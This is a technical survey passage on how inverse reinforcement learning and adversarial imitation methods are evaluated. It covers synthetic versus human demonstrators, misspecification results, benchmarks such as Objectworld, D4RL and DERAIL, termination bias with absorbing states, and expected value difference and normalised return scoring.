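Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the warning about synthetic data but does not settle which reward to choose. Chirra and colleagues compared the AIRL and GAIL formulas with one that a language model helped discover, and the new formula did best. All their demonstrators were PPO agents, so the result does not show which formula would do best with human demonstrators.

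*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares human demonstrations with machine-generated ones for training robot policies. Both sets had the same number of episodes and the same source of starting states, and were used to train the same policy on the same budget. After supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning, the policies succeeded 97.7% of the time with human data and 56.7% with generated data, even though the generated set contained only successful episodes. The generated motions differed from the human ones. When the researchers limited the generator's speed and rotation to levels measured in people, the untuned policy could predict the generated data slightly better than the human data. The human data were easier to learn from here, the reverse of what the discussion of pauses and memory might suggest. This is not a repeat of the Adroit comparison, because the generator was a controller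 guided by a language model and not an agent trained on the true reward.

Generated data can do better when they start from human demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes MimicGen, a 2023 system that turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. Policies trained on the generated demonstrations performed about as well as policies trained on additional human ones. According to the survey, demonstrations adapted from people keep human habits, whereas motion planners move more smoothly than people and reinforcement learning may find strategies that no person would show.

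A common shortcut for simulating a human demonstrator is to add random noise to a good policy. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), demonstrations by real people had an average reward of 12.3 in a driving task, compared with 13.1 for simulated ones. In a pole-balancing task, the averages were 30.3 and 26.6. Similar rewards don't show that a simulated demonstrator behaves like a person, however. The paper treats tests with real people as essential because synthetic data may never contain the kinds of mistakes that people make.

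### When the demonstrator and the method share a model

Testing a method on demonstrations generated from its own assumptions is circular. If an evaluator generates Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and gives them to a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality, a good score shows that the method can invert that model. This is a useful check because many methods fail it through programming errors or poor optimisation, but it doesn't show how well the method works when the demonstrator doesn't fit the model.

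The three-state example shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The method knows that the reward depends only on the state, assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, and observes the exact probability of every action. The example compares a demonstrator that fits this model with one that is the same except that it looks only two steps ahead, counting the reward of the current step and the discounted reward of the next.

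| State | Goes right, fits the model | Goes right, looks two steps ahead | True reward | Reward recovered from the second demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 85% | 71% | 0 | −0.9 |
| C | 71% | 71% | 1 | 0.1 |

The method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, from the first demonstrator. The second demonstrator sees no reward within two steps of A, so it moves at random there. Because the method assumes that the demonstrator plans far ahead, it accounts for these random moves by inferring a penalty at B that cancels the benefit of reaching C. This wrong reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. An agent that optimises this reward still goes right and earns the full 9 if it starts in B, but if it starts in A, it is indifferent between staying there forever and going to C.

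Pan and colleagues' work on demonstrators of unequal skill has a milder form of this problem. Their method models each demonstrator as a mixture of one optimal and one suboptimal policy. To make the test data, they mixed state-action pairs from two saved versions of a SAC agent, one from early in training and one from the end. When the share of optimal pairs ranged from 10% to 90%, the method estimated each demonstrator's share with an average error below 0.004. A person whose mistakes come in stretches, or change with fatigue, would not fit this mixture. One competing method models mistakes as uniformly random actions, which is not true of these data, so some of the new method's advantage may come from the way the data were made.

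The same experiment does show how much mixed quality can harm a method designed for expert demonstrations. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, GAIL had a return of 5,660 when it trained only on the optimal pairs and 1,387 when it trained on all the pairs. The weaker version of the demonstrator had scored 1,266. IRL theory is also moving away from assuming a single perfect expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a framework for finding the rewards compatible with several imperfect demonstrators.

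### What is proved about wrong behavioural models

A behavioural model is misspecified when the demonstrator does not follow it. Experiments suggest that misspecification can matter more than the demonstrator's mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrator and compared a learner that used the correct model of each kind with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies learners with incorrect assumptions about which options the person had. In the worst case, the learner interprets the person's choice as the worst possible one under the true reward and updates towards the opposite reward. Other incorrect assumptions about the options did much less damage.

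Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one pessimistic and one optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that in any environment with continuous actions, and for any dataset, there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the assumed model for which the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, and Hong and colleagues consider this kind of model error unlikely in practice.

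For the optimistic result, let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the recovered ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, both under $\theta^*$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller bound on the error. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter increases, it must not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails, but in gridworlds and a lunar-landing game they found that small errors in the model did not cause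 large errors in the reward. They tested simulated biases and one derived from real people's play.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They measure the error with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 for rewards that order all policies identically to 1 for opposite rewards. Their results for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are as follows:

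- A wrong noise level, such as the wrong $\beta$, does no harm to the recovered ordering of policies.
- A wrong discount factor, however slightly wrong, allows a STARC distance of at least 0.5, which they describe as nearly unrelated rewards. This holds unless actions have no effect on what happens next.
- Wrong transition probabilities, however slightly wrong, allow an equally large error.
- Arbitrarily small changes to the demonstrator's policy can also defeat any guarantee of a smaller distance than 1.

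The last result occurs because very different rewards can lead to almost the same behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator who pursues 0.01 times the true reward in the example goes right from B 50.4% of the time, while one who pursues −0.01 times the true reward, and so wants the opposite, does so 49.8% of the time. A small flaw in the model or a small sample can hide that difference.

The discount result is more surprising. Suppose the demonstrator discounts at 0.8 while the method and the evaluator use 0.9. Shaping the true reward at 0.8, with a potential of 100 in C and 0 elsewhere, adds 80 to the step from B to C, −20 to each step that stays in C, and −100 to the step from C back to B. The demonstrator behaves identically under the original and shaped rewards, so the method returns the same answer for both. But at a discount of 0.9, going right and staying in C beats going left and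 staying in A by 9 under the original reward and loses by 91 under the shaped one, so no recovered reward can be close to both. If the two discount factors were closer, a larger potential would have the same effect.

These are worst cases over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them, provided the true reward is still allowed. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state would rule out the shaped reward just described, but the method still failed under that restriction with the demonstrator who looked two steps ahead.

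Learning the behavioural model from the same demonstrations is difficult. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model. Shah and colleagues learned the two in separate steps in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties.

### Choosing demonstrators and reporting the choice

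Synthetic demonstrations that fit the method's assumptions are the right first test, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on anything else. With little extra work, an evaluator can then keep the true reward fixed and change the demonstrator, for example by shortening its planning horizon, changing its discount factor, giving it slightly wrong beliefs about the dynamics or making it pause. Plotting the error in the recovered reward against the size of the change directly shows the sensitivity described in the theorems, but few published tests do this.

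Showing that a method works on people requires human demonstrations. A game with an announced score is a useful compromise because the players have been told what to pursue, although they may also care about finishing quickly or avoiding effort. Recordings of people's ordinary activities are the hardest to use because no true reward is available to check against.

Researchers who publish a test with human demonstrators should report who the people were and what instructions they received. For a trained agent, they should report the training algorithm, the stage of training, and whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one. Sampling makes the demonstrations noisy, and noisy demonstrations reveal more about the reward than deterministic ones. Researchers should also report the number and length of the trajectories, any filtering that removed failures, and any subsampling.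 Keeping every 20th step leaves behavioural cloning with a twentieth of the labelled examples, while an adversarial method can still collect more experience in the environment, so a gap between them may shrink on the full data.

Papers should report the demonstrator's true return next to that of a random policy, because normalised scores mean little without it. In the study by Orsini and colleagues, a score of 1 on the human hammer task corresponds to only 0.26 on the synthetic one. The best agent trained on the human hammer data scored 5.55. Its return was far higher than the person's, so it can't have closely copied the person.

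## Choosing test environments, from Objectworld to MuJoCo and D4RL

The environment limits which mistakes a test can expose. The three-state example exposes the error in Reward 2 because it has a state that the demonstrator never enters, but it can't show whether a method can handle a robot's joints or thousands of states. Most IRL evaluations use small grids that a computer can solve exactly, simulated robots, or public datasets of recorded behaviour. Researchers built many of the robot tasks and datasets for ordinary reinforcement learning, and in some a learner can score well without imitating anyone.

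### Gridworlds, Objectworld and Binaryworld

In a gridworld, the state is the agent's cell, the actions are steps to neighbouring cells, and the true reward is usually a number for each cell, such as 1 at a goal and −1 at a pit. The three-state example is a gridworld with one row. A computer can find the exact optimal policy for any reward in a small grid, so a poor score reflects the recovered reward and not a failure of reinforcement learning. A good score shows that the method's inference works when there are few states and the dynamics are known. But if the method learns a separate number for each cell, the test can't show whether it would predict rewards anywhere else.

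Testing whether a learned reward transfers to a new grid requires features that mean the same thing in both grids. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) recounts that many early methods wrote the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) describes Objectworld, a grid whose reward can't be written that way.

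Objects lie at random in the grid, and each has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a different random direction. For each cell, the IRL method receives the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, or a set of yes-or-no versions of those distances. Only two outer colours affect the reward, and all the other colours are distractors. With the rewards set to 1, −1 and 0, the true reward is as follows:

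| | Outer colour 2 within 2 cells | Outer colour 2 farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Outer colour 1 within 3 cells | 1 | −1 |
| Outer colour 1 farther away | 0 | 0 |

Being near colour 2 adds 2 to the reward when colour 1 is also near, and nothing otherwise. A weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases, so no weights can reproduce this reward.

Levine and colleagues used 32-by-32 grids and 8-step demonstrations, and varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 128 and the number of colours from 2 to 12. In the training grid and in four new grids with the objects rearranged, they scored each recovered reward by its expected value difference, the true return lost by optimising it instead of the true reward. Their method models the reward as a smooth nonlinear function of the features. Given 16 or more demonstrations, it consistently found rewards that performed as well as the true one.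 Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward did worse, especially when given raw distances.

Success in the new grids is evidence that a method found the objects that matter, but not that its reward transfers to new dynamics, because moves work the same way in every grid. The demonstrations also came from the maximum entropy model that the winning method assumes. Levine and colleagues think one competitor probably did badly because it expects optimal demonstrations and these were noisy. If so, its low score reflects the choice of demonstrator as well as the difficulty of the reward.

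Later papers use the name Objectworld for easier tests. In *CWAE-IRL*, Kusari (2019) used a 10×10 grid (100 cells instead of 1,024) with two colours and 16-step demonstrations. He compared the methods by looking at maps of their recovered rewards and did not report expected value differences, so readers can't compare results from the two papers. Anyone using Objectworld should report the grid size, the number of colours, and the number and length of the demonstrations.

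Binaryworld tests a different kind of nonlinearity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) presented it as a new benchmark alongside Objectworld. Every cell is randomly blue or red, and a cell's features are the nine colours in the 3-by-3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell from red to blue can therefore turn the best reward into the worst. Methods that assume similar features have similar rewards fail here, and Jin and colleagues describe the earlier method of Levine and colleagues as one of these. A weighted sum of the features cannot represent the reward either, because the reward rises from zero to positive, falls to negative and returns to zero as the number of blue cells increases.

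A method that scores well on Binaryworld can learn a useful summary of its inputs, in this case a count. Few real preferences change so abruptly, so a poor score matters less if the intended application has smooth features. Jin and colleagues designed their method to learn such summaries, so the benchmark suits it.

### The highway simulator

The highway simulator has a more recognisable task. The agent drives on a three-lane road where all other vehicles move at the same constant speed. It can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. The state includes the agent's lane and speed and the positions of the other vehicles, some of which are police cars. The true reward favours driving fast but penalises exceeding speed 2 near police. The effect of speed on the reward therefore depends on whether police are nearby, which again makes the reward nonlinear.

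Researchers can ask people to follow this rule, so the simulator allows a test with human behaviour and a known objective. Levine and colleagues collected human demonstrations of it. Earlier, *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) showed the learned policies on a stretch of road not used in training. An agent that speeds past ordinary cars but slows for police on a new stretch has learned the rule and not just the places where the demonstrator slowed down. The test provides little evidence about real traffic, because the other vehicles never brake, yield or change lanes in response to the agent.

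### MuJoCo locomotion

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and its walking and running robots are the most common test for adversarial methods. The state consists of joint angles and velocities, and the actions are motor torques. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid add a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and the episode ends if it falls.

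A high score shows that a method can learn continuous control from a few recordings. It doesn't show that the method recovered the reward, because researchers usually score the policy trained alongside the reward. The easier robots also no longer separate methods well. Orsini and colleagues compared ways of regularising the discriminator and saw little or no benefit on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but the choice mattered on Humanoid and the Adroit hand tasks.

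The advantage over behavioural cloning can also come from keeping only every 20th step of each demonstration. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) follows the original GAIL experiments in doing this, but reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL when cloning is given the full trajectories.

### D4RL and its successors

D4RL is a collection of recorded datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020 for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log that includes rewards. To use it for IRL, an evaluator hides the rewards during training and uses them afterwards for scoring. Besides MuJoCo locomotion, it has several groups of tasks that are useful for IRL:

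| Tasks | State | Action | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit hand (pen, door, hammer, moving a ball) | Joint angles and object positions | Joint movements | Progress towards the target, plus bonuses |
| Mazes (a point or a four-legged robot) | Position and velocity, plus the robot's joints | Forces or torques | Reaching the goal |
| Kitchen (a robot arm) | Arm joints and positions of appliances | Joint velocities | Number of subtasks finished, such as opening the microwave |

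Success with the Adroit human recordings shows that a method can handle human behaviour in a difficult control task. Success in a maze can show that a method joins pieces of different trajectories into a new route, and success in the kitchen can show that it handles a task with several parts. The kitchen score counts finished subtasks, so it can't show whether the method inferred why the person did them in a particular order.

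An evaluator has to check whether the recorded agent was pursuing the logged reward. Fu and colleagues deliberately included poor or irrelevant data to test whether offline methods could use it. In the point mazes, a planner steered the agent to randomly chosen goals, but the logged reward is for reaching one particular goal. An IRL method that correctly inferred the changing goals would score badly against that reward. Two of the three kitchen datasets also contain behaviour unrelated to the target task, and one of these has no trajectory that completes it. The locomotion datasets range from random to expert behaviour. The "expert" datasets and the kitchen dataset of complete demonstrations are the natural choices for IRL, while the others are better for testing methods designed to handle data of mixed quality.

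How a dataset is stored can also restrict a test. Orsini and colleagues had to leave out the human pen data because their version stored it as a single very long trajectory. They also could not easily replay the human hammer demonstrations that looked like failures, because the data contained the policy's observations but not the full simulator state.

Two newer projects help with maintaining datasets. Minari is a dataset library from the Farama Foundation, which also maintains Gymnasium, the successor to the Gym package that D4RL used. It offers versions of many D4RL datasets for current environments, along with new datasets, and stores each dataset with a record of the environment that produced it. IL-Datasets, which Gavenski and colleagues introduced in 2024, is specifically for imitation learning. It supplies trained expert policies, tools for recording them, ready-made datasets and implementations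 of common methods, so that researchers can compare methods on the same data without each training their own expert.

Neither project makes old and new scores comparable. The D4RL locomotion datasets labelled v0 and v2 contain different recordings. Environment versions can also differ in their observations and rewards. Ant's observation has 111 numbers in v2, 27 in v4 and 105 in v5, so a reward network trained on one version can't accept input from another. In v5, a robot no longer receives the survival bonus on the step in which it falls. Researchers should report the dataset and environment versions, and rerun baselines instead of copying scores from a paper that used other versions.

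### Termination bias

Standard code treats every reward after an episode ends as zero, which is correct for the true reward but can badly distort a learned one. Whatever the demonstrator did, an agent tries to prolong the episode if the learned reward is always positive, because the agent would lose future reward by ending it. If the learned reward is always negative, the agent tries to end the episode, because zero is better.

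Suppose the three-state example ended as soon as the agent entered C. Under the flat discriminator's constant reward of 0.69, going right from B would earn 0.69 and avoiding C forever would earn 6.93. If the constant were −0.69, going right would earn more than avoiding C, so the agent would go to C as quickly as possible.

Training the discriminator does not necessarily remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert that goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner makes the same trip but returns once to the first state before reaching the goal. The step from the first state to the second makes up half of each agent's steps, so the discriminator outputs one half for it. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so the output is two thirds. The output for the step back is zero. The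 corresponding GAIL rewards, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

The incentive to loop is hard to outweigh. Looping forever from the second state earns about 34.5. For the single step into the goal to earn as much, the discriminator's output for that step would have to be within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) reach a similar conclusion for an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. When the discount factor is above 0.618, an agent earns more by alternating between expert and other actions than by finishing the task, and most experiments use discount factors close to 1.

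On a task with a survival bonus, the same bias inflates the score. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with rewards from an untrained discriminator that output one half for every step. Without using any demonstrations, the agent earned about a third of the expert's return and outperformed behavioural cloning. An agent collects more of the constant reward the longer it stays upright, and staying upright is most of what Hopper requires.

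### Detecting the bias with EarlyTerm

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned this into a pair of tests for their suite of small diagnostic tasks. The agent moves from a first state to a second, where it can either go back or end the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 10 steps. Every step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert keeps going in the first task and stops as soon as possible in the second. The exact returns, with normalised scores in brackets, are as follows:

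| Behaviour | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the limit | 10 (1) | −10 (−3.27) |
| Act at random | 3.875 (0) | −3.875 (0) |
| Stop as soon as possible | 2 (−0.31) | −2 (1) |

A learner with a fixed preference for long or short episodes gets a perfect score on one task and does worse than random on the other, so only a learner that responds to the demonstrations can pass both.

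Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. So if a paper says only that it used "GAIL" on a task with variable episode lengths, readers can't tell the direction of the bias.

### Absorbing states

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for what happens after the episode ends. The program takes each demonstration or learner trajectory that reached a true ending and adds a step into an artificial absorbing state, which then leads only to itself. An extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are zero. The discriminator trains on these added steps along with the rest, so it can learn whether the expert tends to end episodes. If the last real step earns $r_{\text{last}}$ and each later step in the absorbing state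 earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, the return from the last real step onwards becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}.$$

In the looping example, the expert reaches the absorbing state more often than a looping learner does, so the discriminator's output there is above one half and the reward is above 0.69. Finishing is worth at least $0.99 \times 0.69/0.01$, or about 69, more than the 34.5 from looping. Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing this discounted sum directly was much less stable than letting the reinforcement learner estimate it from the added steps.

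They used 600 human demonstrations to test the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly. With the GAIL reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely. With their full method, it soon learned to imitate the demonstrators.

Adding absorbing states also changed a comparison between reward formulas. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, episodes vary in length, and longer episodes go with better behaviour. The always-positive GAIL reward did much better than the others on these tasks without absorbing states, but its lead vanished once they were added. Much of its apparent advantage had come from its bias toward long episodes rather than from imitation.

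Adding an absorbing state requires data that distinguish a true ending, such as a fall, from a time limit. Adding one after a time limit would train the discriminator as if the expert had chosen to stop. D4RL and Minari label the two cases differently, but an evaluator should check that the loading code keeps the labels separate.

A single absorbing state may also be too crude when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds. In two of the five tasks, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it also ends if the agent opens the wrong door, opens the doors in the wrong order, or touches lava. The table gives success rates over three random seeds, with 20 episodes each.

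| Learner's reward | Empty room | Key and door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| $\log D$, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| With an absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| AIRL formula, either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

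With four doors, the absorbing-state method succeeded about as often as an agent that opens one at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the absorbing state's reward, which can make up most of the return and which the agent receives whichever door it opens. The result may exaggerate the problem, because they rewrote the method to use a different reinforcement learning algorithm and suspect that their version trained unstably. They also used only three seeds.

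Jena and colleagues conclude that the AIRL formula overcomes both biases, since its reward can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues disagree because the discriminator easily recognises the learner early in training, so most of the learner's rewards are negative and it learns to end episodes quickly. The disagreement partly reflects the choice of tasks. Jena and colleagues used tasks where the expert finishes quickly, while Kostrikov and colleagues were concerned with tasks where the expert must survive.

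### Fixed-length episodes

Making every episode the same length also avoids the problem. The seals package, which contains the DERAIL tasks, also has versions of the MuJoCo robot tasks that continue after a fall. A constant reward then gives every behaviour the same return, so a learner can't gain by prolonging or ending an episode. The evaluator has to train and record a new expert in these versions, because recordings that stop at a fall have the wrong length. Fixing the length of only the learner's episodes creates a mismatch with the demonstrator's, as happened with the human Adroit data.

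Fixed-length episodes are better for comparing reward formulas. If episodes in the intended application can end early, as when a robot breaks the object it was carrying, the evaluator should also test with variable lengths. Training one agent on a constant reward of 1 and another on −1 then shows how much of the score is available without demonstrations. These two runs take little compute, and the Hopper and empty-room results show how high such scores can be.

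### Tests for one ability at a time

Each of the other DERAIL tasks also isolates one difficulty. In RiskyPath, the agent can take a safe two-step route to a goal or gamble on a shortcut that leads to a reward of −100 half the time. Maximum entropy IRL did poorly because it scores whole trajectories as if the demonstrator could choose the gamble's outcome. The causal version, which accounts for chance, did well.

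InitShift tests learners in a state that the demonstrations never visit. The expert starts at the root of a small decision tree and always goes right, while the learner starts on the left branch. Every method that learned from demonstrations failed. Those that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random, because they had learned that going right is good, and on the left branch it is wrong. No demonstration shows what to do on the left branch, so these failures don't indicate a programming error. The same lack of information explains why Reward 2 in the three-state example is wrong in A.

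Behavioural cloning had mixed results in the suite. It was close to optimal on a grid with 20 irrelevant noise inputs and matched the expert on a task with 50 input numbers, where most other methods fell short. It performed close to random when it had to follow a curve or sort a list. Freire and colleagues conjecture that cloning generalises less well to new states than methods with a built-in bias towards goal-directed behaviour.

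DERAIL runs quickly and can locate faults that would be hard to see in a complex robot task. But each method received as many expert steps as it took training steps, 500,000 in all, so the results don't show what happens when demonstrations are scarce. Freire and colleagues also used default settings for most parameters and scored only the learned policies. Passing DERAIL is therefore a reason to try harder tests, but it isn't evidence that a method recovers rewards.

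MAGICAL, which Toyer and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests generalisation more directly. A robot in a flat workspace pushes coloured blocks, for instance into a corner or groups of the same colour. The demonstrations come from one arrangement, and the test versions change the blocks' positions, colours, shapes or number, or the physics. Toyer and colleagues found that existing methods overfitted badly to the demonstrated arrangement. Standard remedies, such as training on altered images, helped with changes in appearance but not when the new arrangement required substantially different behaviour. An IRL method should have an advantage when the behaviour has to change, if its reward captures the goal.

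The Labyrinth benchmark of 2025 uses mazes to control tests of generalisation more exactly. The evaluator sets the layout, start and goal, and can verify that no test maze appeared in training. The optimal action is known in every cell, so the evaluator can see where a policy goes wrong as well as whether it reaches the goal. Variants hide part of the maze, add keys and doors, or make floors icy. Because the goal is always to get through the maze, even a perfect score is little evidence that a method could infer a complicated preference.

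### Matching the environment to the claim

No single environment supports every claim, and an evaluator should start from the property that matters for the intended use.

| Property under test | Suitable environment | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference with known dynamics | Small gridworld | Solve it exactly for both rewards |
| Nonlinear reward with irrelevant features | Objectworld | Rearrange the objects for the test |
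| Reward that depends on a pattern of inputs | Binaryworld | Test on newly coloured grids |
| Known rule that people can demonstrate | Highway simulator | Use a new stretch of road |
| Handling of chance events | RiskyPath | Compare with causal maximum entropy IRL |
| Imitation rather than termination bias | EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Require a pass on both |
| Continuous control | Fixed-length MuJoCo, including Humanoid | Run cloning on the full trajectories |
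| Learning from people | Adroit human data, complete kitchen data | Check that the demonstrations succeeded |
| Learning from a fixed log | D4RL or Minari | Check what the recorded agent was pursuing |
| Generalisation to new arrangements | MAGICAL or Labyrinth | Keep test arrangements out of training |
| Transfer to new dynamics | Gridworlds with altered transitions | Optimise the recovered reward again in each one |

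## Scoring the policy by expected value difference and normalised return

If the evaluator knows the true reward, the most direct way to score a recovered reward is to let an agent optimise it and measure how much true return the agent loses. Levine and colleagues proposed this score in 2011 and called it the expected value difference (EVD). Later gridworld papers adopted the name, but not always the same calculation.

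### Computing the expected value difference

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, averaged over the start states. Let $\pi^*_R$ be an optimal policy for the true reward and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ an optimal policy for the recovered reward $\hat R$. Then

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\hat R) = J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}).$$

Both terms use the true reward, and the recovered reward matters only through the policy it produces. Positive scaling and potential shaping therefore leave the EVD unchanged. It is never negative, and 0 means that the agent loses nothing. In a small MDP the calculation has three steps:

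1. Solve the MDP with the recovered reward in place of the true one, and keep the best action in each state.
2. Hold that policy fixed and compute its value under the true reward. The values satisfy one linear equation per state, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]$, so a computer can solve for them exactly.
3. Solve the MDP with the true reward and subtract the result of step 2 from the optimal value.

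In the three-state example, an agent that optimises Reward 1 goes right in every state and earns a true return of 9 from B, so the EVD is 0. An agent that optimises Reward 2 goes to A and stays there, earning a true return of 0, so the EVD is 9. This is the worst possible score here because no policy earns less than 0.

Reward 3, which gives 0.6 in A, ranks settling in A above shuttling between B and C. But it also has an EVD of 0, because EVD tests only the policy that a perfect optimiser would choose.

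Arora and Doshi describe a close relative, the inverse learning error (ILE):

$$\mathrm{ILE} = \lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi_E} \rVert_p.$$

Here $V^{\pi_E}$ lists the value of every state under the expert's policy and $V^{\hat\pi_E}$ lists the values under the policy learned from the recovered reward, both computed with the true reward. ILE covers all states, including those where no episode starts, so Arora and Doshi also recommend it for measuring generalisation. For Reward 2 the differences are 8.1 in A, 9 in B and 9 in C. Taking the largest gives an ILE of 9, while summing them gives 26.1. A sum tends to grow with the number of states, so a paper that reports ILE must state which norm it used. Unlike EVD, ILE is positive when the learner outperforms a suboptimal expert, because the norm removes the sign of the difference.

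### The transfer version

A method can score well on its training map by learning where the demonstrator went without learning why they went there. Levine and colleagues therefore computed EVD on both the training map and new maps, and repeated each test eight times.

In the transfer version, the evaluator keeps the recovered reward function fixed and generates a new map without demonstrations. The function computes a reward from each new state's features. An agent optimises those rewards, and the evaluator compares its true return with the best possible return on the new map. The reward must be built from features that exist on both maps, as Levine and colleagues stated in 2010.

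Suppose the true reward in the three-state example comes from a charger in C. One method learns to reward the charger and another to reward the right-hand cell. Both have an EVD of 0 in training. If the evaluator moves the charger to A, the first method still has an EVD of 0, but the second sends its agent to the wrong end and has an EVD of 9.

The same pattern appeared in the highway simulator. With discrete features, the method of Levine and colleagues was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training roads, but much better on new ones. They concluded that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward in terms of the wrong features. Jin and colleagues found something similar on Binaryworld. Their method and the one by Levine and colleagues both did well in training, but the newer method did significantly better on transfer. A paper that reports only training scores leaves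 out the comparison most likely to show a difference between methods.

### Normalised return

An EVD of 9 means little to a reader who doesn't know the scale of the task. Normalised return fixes the scale with two reference policies:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J_R(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. In the three-state example, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability earns about 3.10 from B. The policy from Reward 1 scores 1, and the policy from Reward 2 scores $(0 - 3.10)/(9 - 3.10)$, or about −0.53. Optimising Reward 2 is therefore worse than acting at random.

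If the expert is optimal, the normalised return equals 1 − EVD/gap, where the gap is the expert's return minus the random policy's. The two measures therefore give the same information about a recovered reward on a single map, but their averages over several maps can differ. On a map where the random policy earns 8.9 and the expert earns 9, a policy that earns 8.5 has an EVD of only 0.5 but a normalised return of −4. One such map can dominate an average, so evaluators should check the size of the gap before they normalise.

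Normalised return is more common than EVD in simulated robotics, where no one can compute the optimal policy exactly. Papers in that field usually report it for the in-loop policy, so the score measures how well that policy imitates the expert rather than how good the recovered reward is.

### What changes the score when the reward stays the same

**Start states.** The wrong reward recovered from the demonstrator who looked only two steps ahead has an EVD of 0 from B. From A, the same reward leaves an agent indifferent between staying and going to C, so the EVD can be anywhere from 0 to 8.1. An evaluator who tests only from the demonstrator's start state will miss errors of this kind.

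The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so its EVD depends on how the solver breaks ties. In the example, the EVD is 0 if the solver picks "right" whenever actions tie, 9 if it picks "left", and about 5.9 if it chooses at random. Evaluators can detect this problem by reporting the best and worst EVD over the tied policies, or at least by running the all-zero reward as a control.

**Discount factor.** The policy from Reward 2 goes left at all three discount factors in the table, but its scores change.

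| Discount factor | EVD of Reward 2 | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −0.50 |

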